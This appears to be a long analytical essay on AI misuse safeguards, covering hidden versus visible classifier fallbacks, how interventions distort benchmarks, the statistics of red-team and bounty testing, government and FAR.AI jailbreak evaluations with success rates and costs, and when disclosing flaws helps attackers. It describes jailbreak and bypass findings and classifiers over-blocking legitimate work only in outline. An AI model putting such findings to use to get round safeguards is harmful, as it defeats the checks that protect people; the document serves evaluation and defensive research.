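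Later evidence suggests that Anthropic needed time to refine the classifiers more than it needed to hide the safeguard. In June it warned that users might see more false positives during this work. By September, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed frontier development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives", even though the safeguard had become visible. This evidence is limited because Anthropic gives no numbers, and if few people work in a category, it may produce few errors in total even when many of its blocks are wrong.

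Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for refusals in this category even when the model has produced no output, as it does for biology and for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. An attacker who sends thousands of variations has to pay for them. An honest customer whose request the classifier blocks by mistake also pays, but can at least see that the request was blocked and stop sending it.

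### Why 0.03 percent may be a large share

Ready took the 0.03 percent to be a share of developers, but it was a share of traffic, and Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from a few organizations. Suppose that exactly 0.1 percent of organizations accounted for all of them. If all organizations were equally active, this group would send 0.1 percent of the traffic, and the safeguard would affect

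0.03 / 0.1 = 30 percent

of its requests. With half as many organizations the figure would be 60 percent.

Companies that build AI models probably use Claude more than most customers do. If the affected organizations sent ten times as many requests as the average, the share would fall to 3 percent. Without data on their activity, outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate. But even if the safeguard affects only a small share of total traffic, it could seriously affect the people whose work it targets and others whose work merely resembles it.

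The visible safeguards also intervene more often in some kinds of use than in others. More than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to the older model, according to early Anthropic data quoted by Interconnects. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, about 21 percent of trials ended with the older model taking over.

### What a hidden intervention does to a benchmark

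Suppose a model without the safeguard would solve 80 percent of the tasks in a benchmark. The safeguard silently affects a tenth of the tasks and cuts the success rate on them to 40 percent. The expected score is then

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent.

An evaluator who sees only the 76 percent cannot recover what happened, because other causes lead to the same result.

| Cause | Calculation | Expected score |
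|---|---|---|
| A safeguard halves success on 10% of tasks | 0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 40 | 76% |
| A safeguard prevents success on 5% of tasks | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 | 76% |
| The model is slightly worse at everything | 1.00 × 76 | 76% |

The overall score falls by the share of affected tasks multiplied by the average drop on those tasks. The evaluator may not notice this. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of an 80 percent score is four percentage points, so chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

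An evaluator who suspects a particular subject can do better by comparing tasks on it with similar tasks on another subject. With 25 tasks in each group, a difference between 80 and 40 percent would be about three times its standard error. The evaluator would still have to show that the first group was not harder, perhaps by running an older model on both. If the older model did better than the new one only on the suspected subject, a hidden safeguard would become a more likely explanation.

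The frontier-development safeguard was meant to reduce the model's ability to speed up AI research. It would therefore have distorted measurements of that ability, which are especially important to governments and outside researchers. FrontierSWE, for example, is a benchmark of 17 very long engineering problems, some of which involve designing new methods for training models. Someone who ran it on the public version could have underestimated the model and been falsely reassured. Anthropic could avoid this error by testing the model without the safeguard, but most outsiders could not.

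When a fallback is visible, its effect can be measured. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored 82.7 percent. Anthropic could count the fallbacks, which occurred in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, so readers can estimate how much they lowered its score. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on all other trials, the fallbacks account for the whole 3.7-point difference, an average loss of about 18 points on the trials that fell back. Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of its results for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program without its source code, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task.

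When an API customer has turned on server-side fallback, later requests in a conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does not put a fallback marker in those responses, because no model has declined the requests, but the responses do name the model that answered. Evaluators therefore need to check the model name, because they would underestimate how much of the work the weaker model had done if they counted only the markers.

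### Finding and contesting a mistake

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 now show users when a frontier-development request triggers a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that in the apps, a notice appears and a label identifies the model that answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the request. They can also report a block they think is wrong. The restricted work now includes writing low-level code for certain "non-standard chips", which fits the national-security reason Anthropic gave in June.

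The notice is useful partly because the cause of a block may be hard to find. Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a programmer could trigger the safeguard with a document somebody else wrote. If the safeguard then weakened the answers invisibly, the programmer might spend days changing the code or rewording the question without thinking to remove the document.

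Hiding mistakes also deprives the provider of information. Suppose customers report 5 percent of the mistaken blocks they can see. A classifier that makes 1,000 mistakes would generate about 50 reports, and one that makes 100 would generate about five. If the mistakes are invisible, both will generate almost none, so the reports won't show which classifier is worse. The provider can review a sample of interventions, but it may not know what the customer was trying to do or whether the weakened answer caused a problem later.

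Visible blocks also let customers judge a correction. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the August change to the biology classifier. After that change, customers could compare the new behavior with the old. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 did at launch, and people who work in that field can check whether they see fewer notices.

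It is less clear whether the restriction on frontier development still applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November model, describes visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology but does not mention frontier development. The omission is weak evidence that the company dropped the restriction, because a product page is a summary.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

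OpenAI faced a related complaint nine months before Anthropic did. In early September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. When OpenAI began testing the system later that month, some subscribers who preferred the older GPT-4o noticed that the replies had changed and objected that OpenAI was overriding their choice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

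OpenAI intended the switch to help the person who triggered it, whereas Anthropic intended its safeguard to make the answer less useful to that person. A prominent warning might also embarrass or upset someone in distress, so OpenAI had a better case for a discreet change. Still, users had to suspect a switch before they would ask about it, and someone who valued a particular model's manner could reasonably want to know when another model had replaced it.

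Routing also interferes less with measurement, because the replacement is a complete model that evaluators can often test separately to see whether it handles such conversations better. The hidden, weakened version of Fable 5 was harder to study because nobody outside Anthropic could select it and compare it with the ordinary one.

### When to hide a safeguard's action

Hiding an intervention offers the most protection when attackers cannot easily check an answer, honest users rarely trigger the safeguard and a mistaken intervention does little harm. These conditions seldom occur together. Weapons instructions are hard to check, but a false answer about a dangerous substance can injure an honest student. Faulty code often does less harm, but a capable attacker can test it. Ordinary developers also could not tell what would trigger the frontier-development safeguard, so mistaken interventions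 were likely and the people affected could not show that one had happened.

A provider can keep much of the benefit without secretly altering answers. It can flag an account for review without telling the user, much as Wilkins's tripwires alert an administrator but not the intruder. The attacker does not learn which request raised the alarm, and an honest user still gets either the model's normal answer or an open refusal. Silent review raises privacy questions, but it does not corrupt the user's work or an evaluator's results.

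If a provider needs to weaken answers for a short time, it could delay the notice instead of omitting it. At the end of the month, it might tell each organization how many of its requests the safeguard affected and their general subject. An attacker would find this much less useful than an immediate notice, because it would not show which wording avoided the safeguard. A company that learned that 30 percent of its requests were affected could ask for a review and recheck the work it had done with those answers.

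## What a test shows when the design is withheld

A company that keeps a safeguard's design secret can still let people attack it and publish the results. For most outsiders, these are the best evidence available. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way, citing thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. How much that proves depends on who the testers were, what they knew about the design and whether they attacked the version people now use.

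### What it means when nobody gets through

Suppose that n attempts to defeat a safeguard are independent and that each has the same unknown chance p of success. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no successes, for example, the success rate is probably below 1 percent.

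About 183 people actively attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers in the company's first bounty program, and none found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one attempt, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar people below about 1.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is reassuring about any one attacker, but if the rate were 1.6 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 such attackers succeeds would be about 80 percent.

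The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. By June 5, 2026, Anthropic had received about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty program for safeguards like Fable 5's, again without a universal jailbreak. If each attempt counts separately, the rule gives a success rate below 0.003 percent. But one participant may send hundreds of versions of the same bad idea, so the attempts are not independent. Anthropic estimates that the attempts took about 1,000 hours in total. The four people who got through in the February 2025 contest needed 50 hours on average, so 1,000 hours is equivalent to 20 efforts of that length. Counted this way, a 50-hour effort could succeed as often as 14 percent of the time. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to a company worried about determined attackers.

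The rule also assumes that future attackers resemble the testers. If the testers do not know the design, their results provide an estimate only for attackers who do not know it either, and adding more testers improves only that estimate.

### The risk that an uninformed test leaves out

The total risk depends on whether the design stays secret. Let L be the chance that attackers learn it, through a leak or by working it out. Then

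total risk = L × (success rate with the design) + (1 − L) × (success rate without it)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is 20 percent and that an attacker succeeds 30 percent of the time with the design and 0.1 percent of the time without it. The total is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 6.08%, or about 6.1 percent.

Almost all of this risk comes from attacks after the design leaks. About 3,000 uninformed attempts without a success would support the 0.1 percent figure, but none of them would test the safeguard against attackers who know the design. Making the safeguard perfect against uninformed attackers would reduce the total only to 6 percent, while cutting informed attackers' success rate from 30 to 3 percent would reduce it to about 0.7 percent. The company is unlikely to learn that it needs to improve the safeguard against informed attackers unless it tests with people who know the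 design.

An outsider who sees only the uninformed result can estimate the total risk less precisely. Even if they know L is 20 percent, the success rate with the design could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the total risk could be anything from 0.08 to about 20.1 percent.

L, the chance of a leak, also grows with time. At 20 percent a year, it reaches 49 percent over three years. A revision helps only if it replaces what leaked. Anthropic's August revision of the Fable 5 biology classifier would have made a stolen copy of the old rules less useful, but if an attacker had learned how the classifier responds to a certain kind of disguise, that knowledge might have remained just as useful.

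### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose an outsider thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong safeguards pass an uninformed test 95 percent of the time. Weak ones pass 60 percent of the time, because testers often miss a weakness they do not know to look for. After a pass, the probability that the safeguard is strong is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 percent.

The outsider began at 50 percent, so the test has added little. If the testers study the design first and let only 10 percent of weak safeguards pass, the result is

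0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 percent.

These figures are also illustrative, but the comparison does not depend on the exact values. A pass is informative when weak safeguards rarely pass. Even if the informed test were so hard that only 70 percent of strong safeguards passed, a pass would still raise confidence in the safeguard to about 88 percent.

Repeating the uninformed test is unlikely to make up for withholding the design, because a weakness that secrecy hides from one team is probably hidden from the next. With these numbers, five passes would bring confidence to about 91 percent, but only if they were independent. Selective publication weakens the evidence further. If the company may take the test twice and announces any pass, a weak safeguard gets an announcement 84 percent of the time, and confidence after the announcement is only 54 percent.

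A failure is more informative than a pass. In the uninformed test, 40 percent of weak safeguards fail but only 5 percent of strong ones do, so a safeguard that fails has about an 11 percent chance of being strong. An outsider can therefore take a failure seriously without knowing anything about the design.

Research on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool learned systems, suggests that weak defenses often pass tests that were not designed to break them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a leading conference. Seven relied on the same flawed mechanism, which made standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. Attacks built for those seven broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial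 Example Defenses*, broke 13 more, although their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 language model defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose which defenses to attack and often had generous computing budgets, so these results do not give a failure rate for commercial safeguards, but they do make the 60 percent in the example look reasonable.

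### What informed testers found

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done much of the informed testing of AI safeguards, under voluntary agreements with the companies. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them details of its safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules. They could also see classifier scores directly and practice on unprotected models.

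The testers found universal jailbreaks in the Constitutional Classifiers and a weakness that let some requests avoid detection entirely. One of the jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the system open to related ones. Some of the vulnerabilities were discovered only after deployment.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access to its safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes access to unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also turned off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. Between May and August 2025, the institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability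 reports. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the test, but would probably have banned a real attacker who set off that many alarms.

VentureBeat's account of the ChatGPT Agent tests allows a rough comparison between two groups of testers. Sixteen researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The testing exposed seven universal exploits, and VentureBeat credits the main breakthrough to UK AISI's access to internal reasoning and policies. The two groups also differed in skills, time and aims, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that access.

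OpenAI pointed out that real attackers lack this access and would find some of the same flaws much harder to discover. That supports keeping the details from attackers, but it also means testers without this access could easily have missed those flaws.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that testers need time as well as access. Its testers found two vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, the testers combined the vulnerabilities with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped at their first judgment, they would have reported both flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

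NIST, which houses CAISI, confirms that the collaboration led to concrete improvements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies for sharing nonpublic tools and details of their safeguards. Such access is becoming more common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that many developers give evaluators at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the estimates err on the side of caution. But most of the public detail about the 2025 tests comes from the companies, which did not say how long each jailbreak took to find. An outsider can conclude that the tests exposed serious flaws and led to repairs, but cannot estimate how many flaws remain.

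### The tests behind Fable 5

Anthropic based its claim that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards are extremely difficult to break on several tests. It designed tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would probably reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. It gave some of these tasks to outside companies, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, and ran public and private bounty programs with the security company Gray Swan. It also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse harmful requests.

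| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One difficult task and several simpler ones |
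| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

Fable 5 clearly did better than its predecessors. The automated attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, with those models' ordinary safeguards in place. When Anthropic released Fable 5, none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on long tasks, although UK AISI was still working on one.

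The public bounty was the largest test but not the most revealing. Its participants made 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two tasks, while UK AISI made progress within hours. The two results are not directly comparable, because UK AISI's first jailbreak only got answers to single questions, while bounty participants had to complete whole tasks. UK AISI also warned that its time and effort should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. Bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and not every attacker would face these restrictions.

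In its account of these tests, Anthropic did not say how much the testers knew about the classifiers' rules. The general design was already public, so the testers had some information, but the results cannot show how well the safeguards would work against someone who had read the constitution or seen the classifiers' scores.

Anthropic (2026) reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognize undisguised attack work, but it does not show how well they resist jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to get past them.

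### A minimum standard for known attacks

Outsiders can also test safeguards without a company's help, using ordinary paid access. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests by the research organization FAR.AI. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it obtained detailed harmful help with at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

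| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 per domain to find one, if one existed. That estimate assumes the attacker has the same tools as the researchers and chooses attacks the same way.

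The choice of tester mattered a great deal for Grok and Gemini. The expert had no inside information about the models, but knowing from experience which techniques tend to work was enough to raise the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. A bound based on random attacks would have badly underestimated what this one person could do.

None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a success rate below about 0.3 percent. But the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the random attacks were representative, about 300,000 of those combinations could work against either model and the test could still plausibly have found none.

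The automated graders also missed about 24 percent of real successes. An attack that worked on exactly 75 percent of requests would therefore have scored about 58 percent on average and not been counted as universal. The zeros may leave out a few such attacks, though probably not many. Human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly selected responses from the older Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

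Timm and colleagues turned the test into the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a company must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets help with the most dangerous tasks. They note that passing does not guarantee security. A failure means that attackers can readily jailbreak the system in ways that published defenses would prevent. This is a sensible way to test a system whose design is secret, because a failure is still informative.

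The standard does not yet cover attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them at this scale would cost too much, although they can be especially effective against well-defended systems. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack of this kind that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Fable 5's result is therefore most informative about attackers who reuse and recombine what is already public.

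### Whether any safeguard could pass an informed test

Informed testing may seem too demanding. Researchers have broken nearly every learned defense they have studied closely, so perhaps every classifier would fail against people who knew exactly how it worked. If so, the test could not separate good safeguards from bad ones, and companies would have little reason to take it.

This objection to a pass-or-fail test is correct. Suppose 5 percent of strong safeguards pass and 1 percent of weak ones do. Nearly all safeguards of both kinds fail, so someone who thought a safeguard was equally likely to be strong or weak would still put the chance that it is strong at about 49 percent after seeing it fail.

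Testers can measure how much work an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. OpenAI and UK AISI did this when they considered how many alarms an attacker would set off before finding a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found some way around every system it tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak had begun to take longer. A pass-or-fail test would have failed every system and missed that improvement.

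The effort needed to break a safeguard can also show how much it depends on secrecy. Suppose a team that does not know the design needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If an equally skilled team that has studied the design needs 40 hours, most of the protection would remain after a leak. If the informed team needs only two hours, most of the protection depends on keeping the design secret. This comparison comes close to directly measuring what Kerckhoffs required, and a company could publish both numbers without revealing the design.

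Testers could read the classifier's rules but still pay for queries, work within a deadline and lose accounts that attract too many flags. Turning off account bans, as OpenAI did, helps testers find more flaws, but keeping the bans gives a better estimate of what an attacker with the same knowledge could achieve.

The severity of a successful bypass also matters. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. This technique led the US government to impose export controls three days after the model's release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That claim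 and the bypass report could both be accurate, since they used different definitions of failure.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic also published lists of the cybersecurity activities that its classifiers should and should not block, which helps outside testers tell whether a result is a failure. The scale would make reports easier to compare, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a score from an independent evaluator than from the company whose safeguard failed.

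Some safeguards that protect people fairly well in practice will still do badly when testers know the design. The attack success rate in such a test is only one part of the total risk, and a company can reasonably argue that its design is unlikely to leak. A company that argues this should say how likely it thinks a leak is and give its evidence.

### When the tested version is not the one in use

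Companies often change a safeguard because a test has exposed a flaw. The change is usually an improvement, but the published result then describes a system that no longer exists. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, for example, that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

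The same difficulty arose with the next model, GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's system card that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the released GPT-5.6 Sol, but they tested a later version than UK AISI had and used weaker methods. OpenAI's repairs may have worked well, but this result cannot show whether UK AISI would also have failed to find a universal jailbreak in the released version.

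Much of the testing for Fable 5 involved a different model. Public bounty participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a separate probe trained on Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the two systems as similar but "not identical". It used a nearly final system prompt to test how Fable 5 handled ordinary harmful requests, and called the results a snapshot from early June.

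Anthropic later made the frontier-development safeguard visible and, by July 1, had added a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this addition and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from which outsiders could estimate a success rate. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic added the cybersecurity classifier but before it narrowed the biology classifier in August. FAR.AI's zero for biology may therefore partly reflect the fact that Anthropic was blocking almost the whole subject at the time.

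Test results for one model may not fully apply to a later one. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5's safeguards permit some work on source-code vulnerabilities. Fable 5's test results are relevant to Opus 5, but they do not cover the newly permitted work or show how well Opus 5's own probe performs. Improvement can also be uneven. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but random attacks yielded more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

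Small changes to safeguards do not necessarily stop a determined attacker. Trajectory Labs developed its most successful jailbreak on an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. The revision delayed the attackers, but most of their earlier work was still useful.

Confidence in a test result should therefore decline as the system changes. Suppose an informed test justifies 90 percent confidence in a safeguard. If there is a 30 percent chance that the company has since changed something important, and an outsider would be at even odds about the changed version, confidence falls to

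0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78 percent.

When the design is secret, outsiders may not be able to estimate that 30 percent. A company can help by publishing the date and configuration of each test, a list of later changes to the safeguards, and whether it repeated the test after each change. It can do this without revealing a rule or threshold.

### Why test questions can stay secret

A test can also mislead when the developer has seen the attacks it uses. Suppose a safeguard blocks 70 percent of attacks, and its developer then trains it on half of the attacks in a test until it blocks all of those. It will score 85 percent on the test, although its protection against new attacks has not changed. Evaluators therefore keep some test attacks hidden from developers, which is called holding them out.

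Keeping held-out questions secret differs from hiding a safeguard's design because the questions have several of the properties that make a cipher key a good secret. An evaluator can draw them from a much larger set, replace them when they leak and explain publicly how the test works. If somebody publishes them, the evaluator loses one test, but the safeguard is no easier to defeat.

Publishing a harmful request may make some models more likely to comply with it. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) compares models' responses to a widely circulated harmful request and to rewordings of it. LLaMA 3.3 refused most of the rewordings but complied with the published version about 85 percent of the time. Qwen 3 complied with almost none of the rewordings but with the published version about 30 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.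 Libert and Henselmans think that exposure to the published request during training created narrow blind spots. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as something unusual in the wording itself. Either way, an evaluator who used only the published request would have seriously misjudged how LLaMA 3.3 handled similar ones.

Who keeps the questions secret also matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a large improvement, but outsiders cannot tell how closely those tests resemble the attacks that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI also checks whether jailbreaks from earlier testing still work on Astra. Such regression tests help ensure that old flaws stay fixed, and they can do this even when the developer knows the questions. To estimate how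 a safeguard will handle unfamiliar attacks, an independent evaluator should choose the questions and keep them from the developer until the test is over.

Secrecy can also hide flaws in a test. The questions might be too easy, or they might be harmless requests that a good safeguard should allow. Timm and colleagues reduced this risk by having outside specialists review half of their 360 requests. The specialists disagreed more about requests on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap. Timm and colleagues reported this disagreement, so readers know to treat those results with more caution. Evaluators can go further by retiring questions after a few rounds and showing them to qualified reviewers, who can then judge whether the earlier scores were fair.

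## When disclosure helps attackers

Publishing a safeguard's weakness can help someone defeat it. Much of the case for openness depends on owners fixing the flaws that others report, a step that Park and Park's model leaves out. But some flaws take a long time to fix, and others have no complete fix. Publishing one of these shows attackers how to exploit it, while defenders can do little about it. In such cases, secrecy can protect people even if the flaw eventually becomes public.

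### Swire's model of when secrecy works

In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), the American law professor Peter Swire set out to explain how soldiers could be right to hide their defenses and cryptographers right to publish theirs. He gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it the first time, but anyone who gets past it knows where it is and can tell others. The value of hiding a defense therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn.

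Computer systems often do badly on all three counts. Swire imagined a program that a hacker could attack in 12 ways, 11 of which would make it freeze permanently. A hacker with only one copy would probably lose it. A hacker with many copies could try each way in turn, losing five or six copies on average before finding the one that worked. People attacking an AI classifier are much like the hacker with many copies if they can easily open new accounts. They are closer to the hacker with one copy if each failed attempt loses them an account that required proof of identity.

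Surveillance is an exception, because attackers can pass a hidden camera many times without learning it is there. But the defender can reveal the camera by acting on what it records. During the First World War, British intelligence decrypted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted to show it to the Americans without revealing to Germany that they could read its codes, so they made the leak appear to come from Mexico. An AI provider that closes an account seconds after a suspicious message has a similar problem, since the timing suggests which message was detected. The provider can hide the cause by waiting, but this gives the attacker more time.

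Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the 2004 version of Swire's model. He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military |

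Supporters of open source assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, and that it improves the design of defenses and spreads good ones to other people. An army can spread a new defense without public disclosure because it knows who its soldiers are and can order them to adopt it. The maker of a popular program often has to tell millions of users about a fix, so attackers will hear about it too.

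The provider of a hosted AI model is more like an army in this respect, because it can update a classifier for every user at once without announcing what was wrong. Other AI companies may have the same flaw, however, and they cannot fix it unless someone tells them. This is a reason to disclose the flaw to those companies, but not necessarily to the public.

The model relies on estimates, including how much attackers learn from each attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised the paper but warned that this is hard to know, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate.

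Others thought Swire had exaggerated the disagreement between the two camps. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), he explained that he wanted to know how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. Barry Fitzgerald, a member of the same mailing list, had pointed out that free software supporters demand disclosure only of programs that people receive. By that standard, a company that keeps a classifier on its own machines has no duty to publish it.

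### Flaws that are hard to repair

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with familiar arguments from computer security, including that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether these arguments hold for AI.

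Publication helps only attackers who can use the information and would not have obtained it anyway. It therefore helps moderately skilled people most. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who want to misuse a model, 50 could discover a particular jailbreak themselves, 250 would need a technical description to build it, and 700 would need finished text to paste. Publishing the description would add 250 attackers, and publishing the finished text would add 950.

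Defenders benefit from disclosure only if a good solution exists and they can put it in place. Software often meets both conditions, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Locks did not meet them in 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

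Many misuses of AI exploit habits that are even harder to change than locks. Criminals have used AI-generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognize one another by voice. No software update can change that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

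Their conclusion was about AI research in general, so it does not transfer directly to safeguards. A provider can install a new classifier centrally, so a fix is much easier to distribute than a new lock or social habit. But the fix may be incomplete. For instance, UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6.

The speed of the repair can decide whether publication does more good than harm. Suppose 50 attackers already know a jailbreak, and the provider will take 60 days to notice and fix it if nobody reports it. The attackers then have 50 × 60 = 3,000 attacker-days to use it. If a researcher publishes a description, 300 attackers know the method, but the provider starts work immediately. Publication then reduces the number of attacker-days only if the fix takes less than 10 days.

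| What the researcher does | Attackers who know | Days until the repair | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Publishes, and the repair is quick | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Publishes, and the repair is slow | 300 | 30 | 9,000 |
| Reports privately, and the repair is quick | 50 | 3 | 150 |

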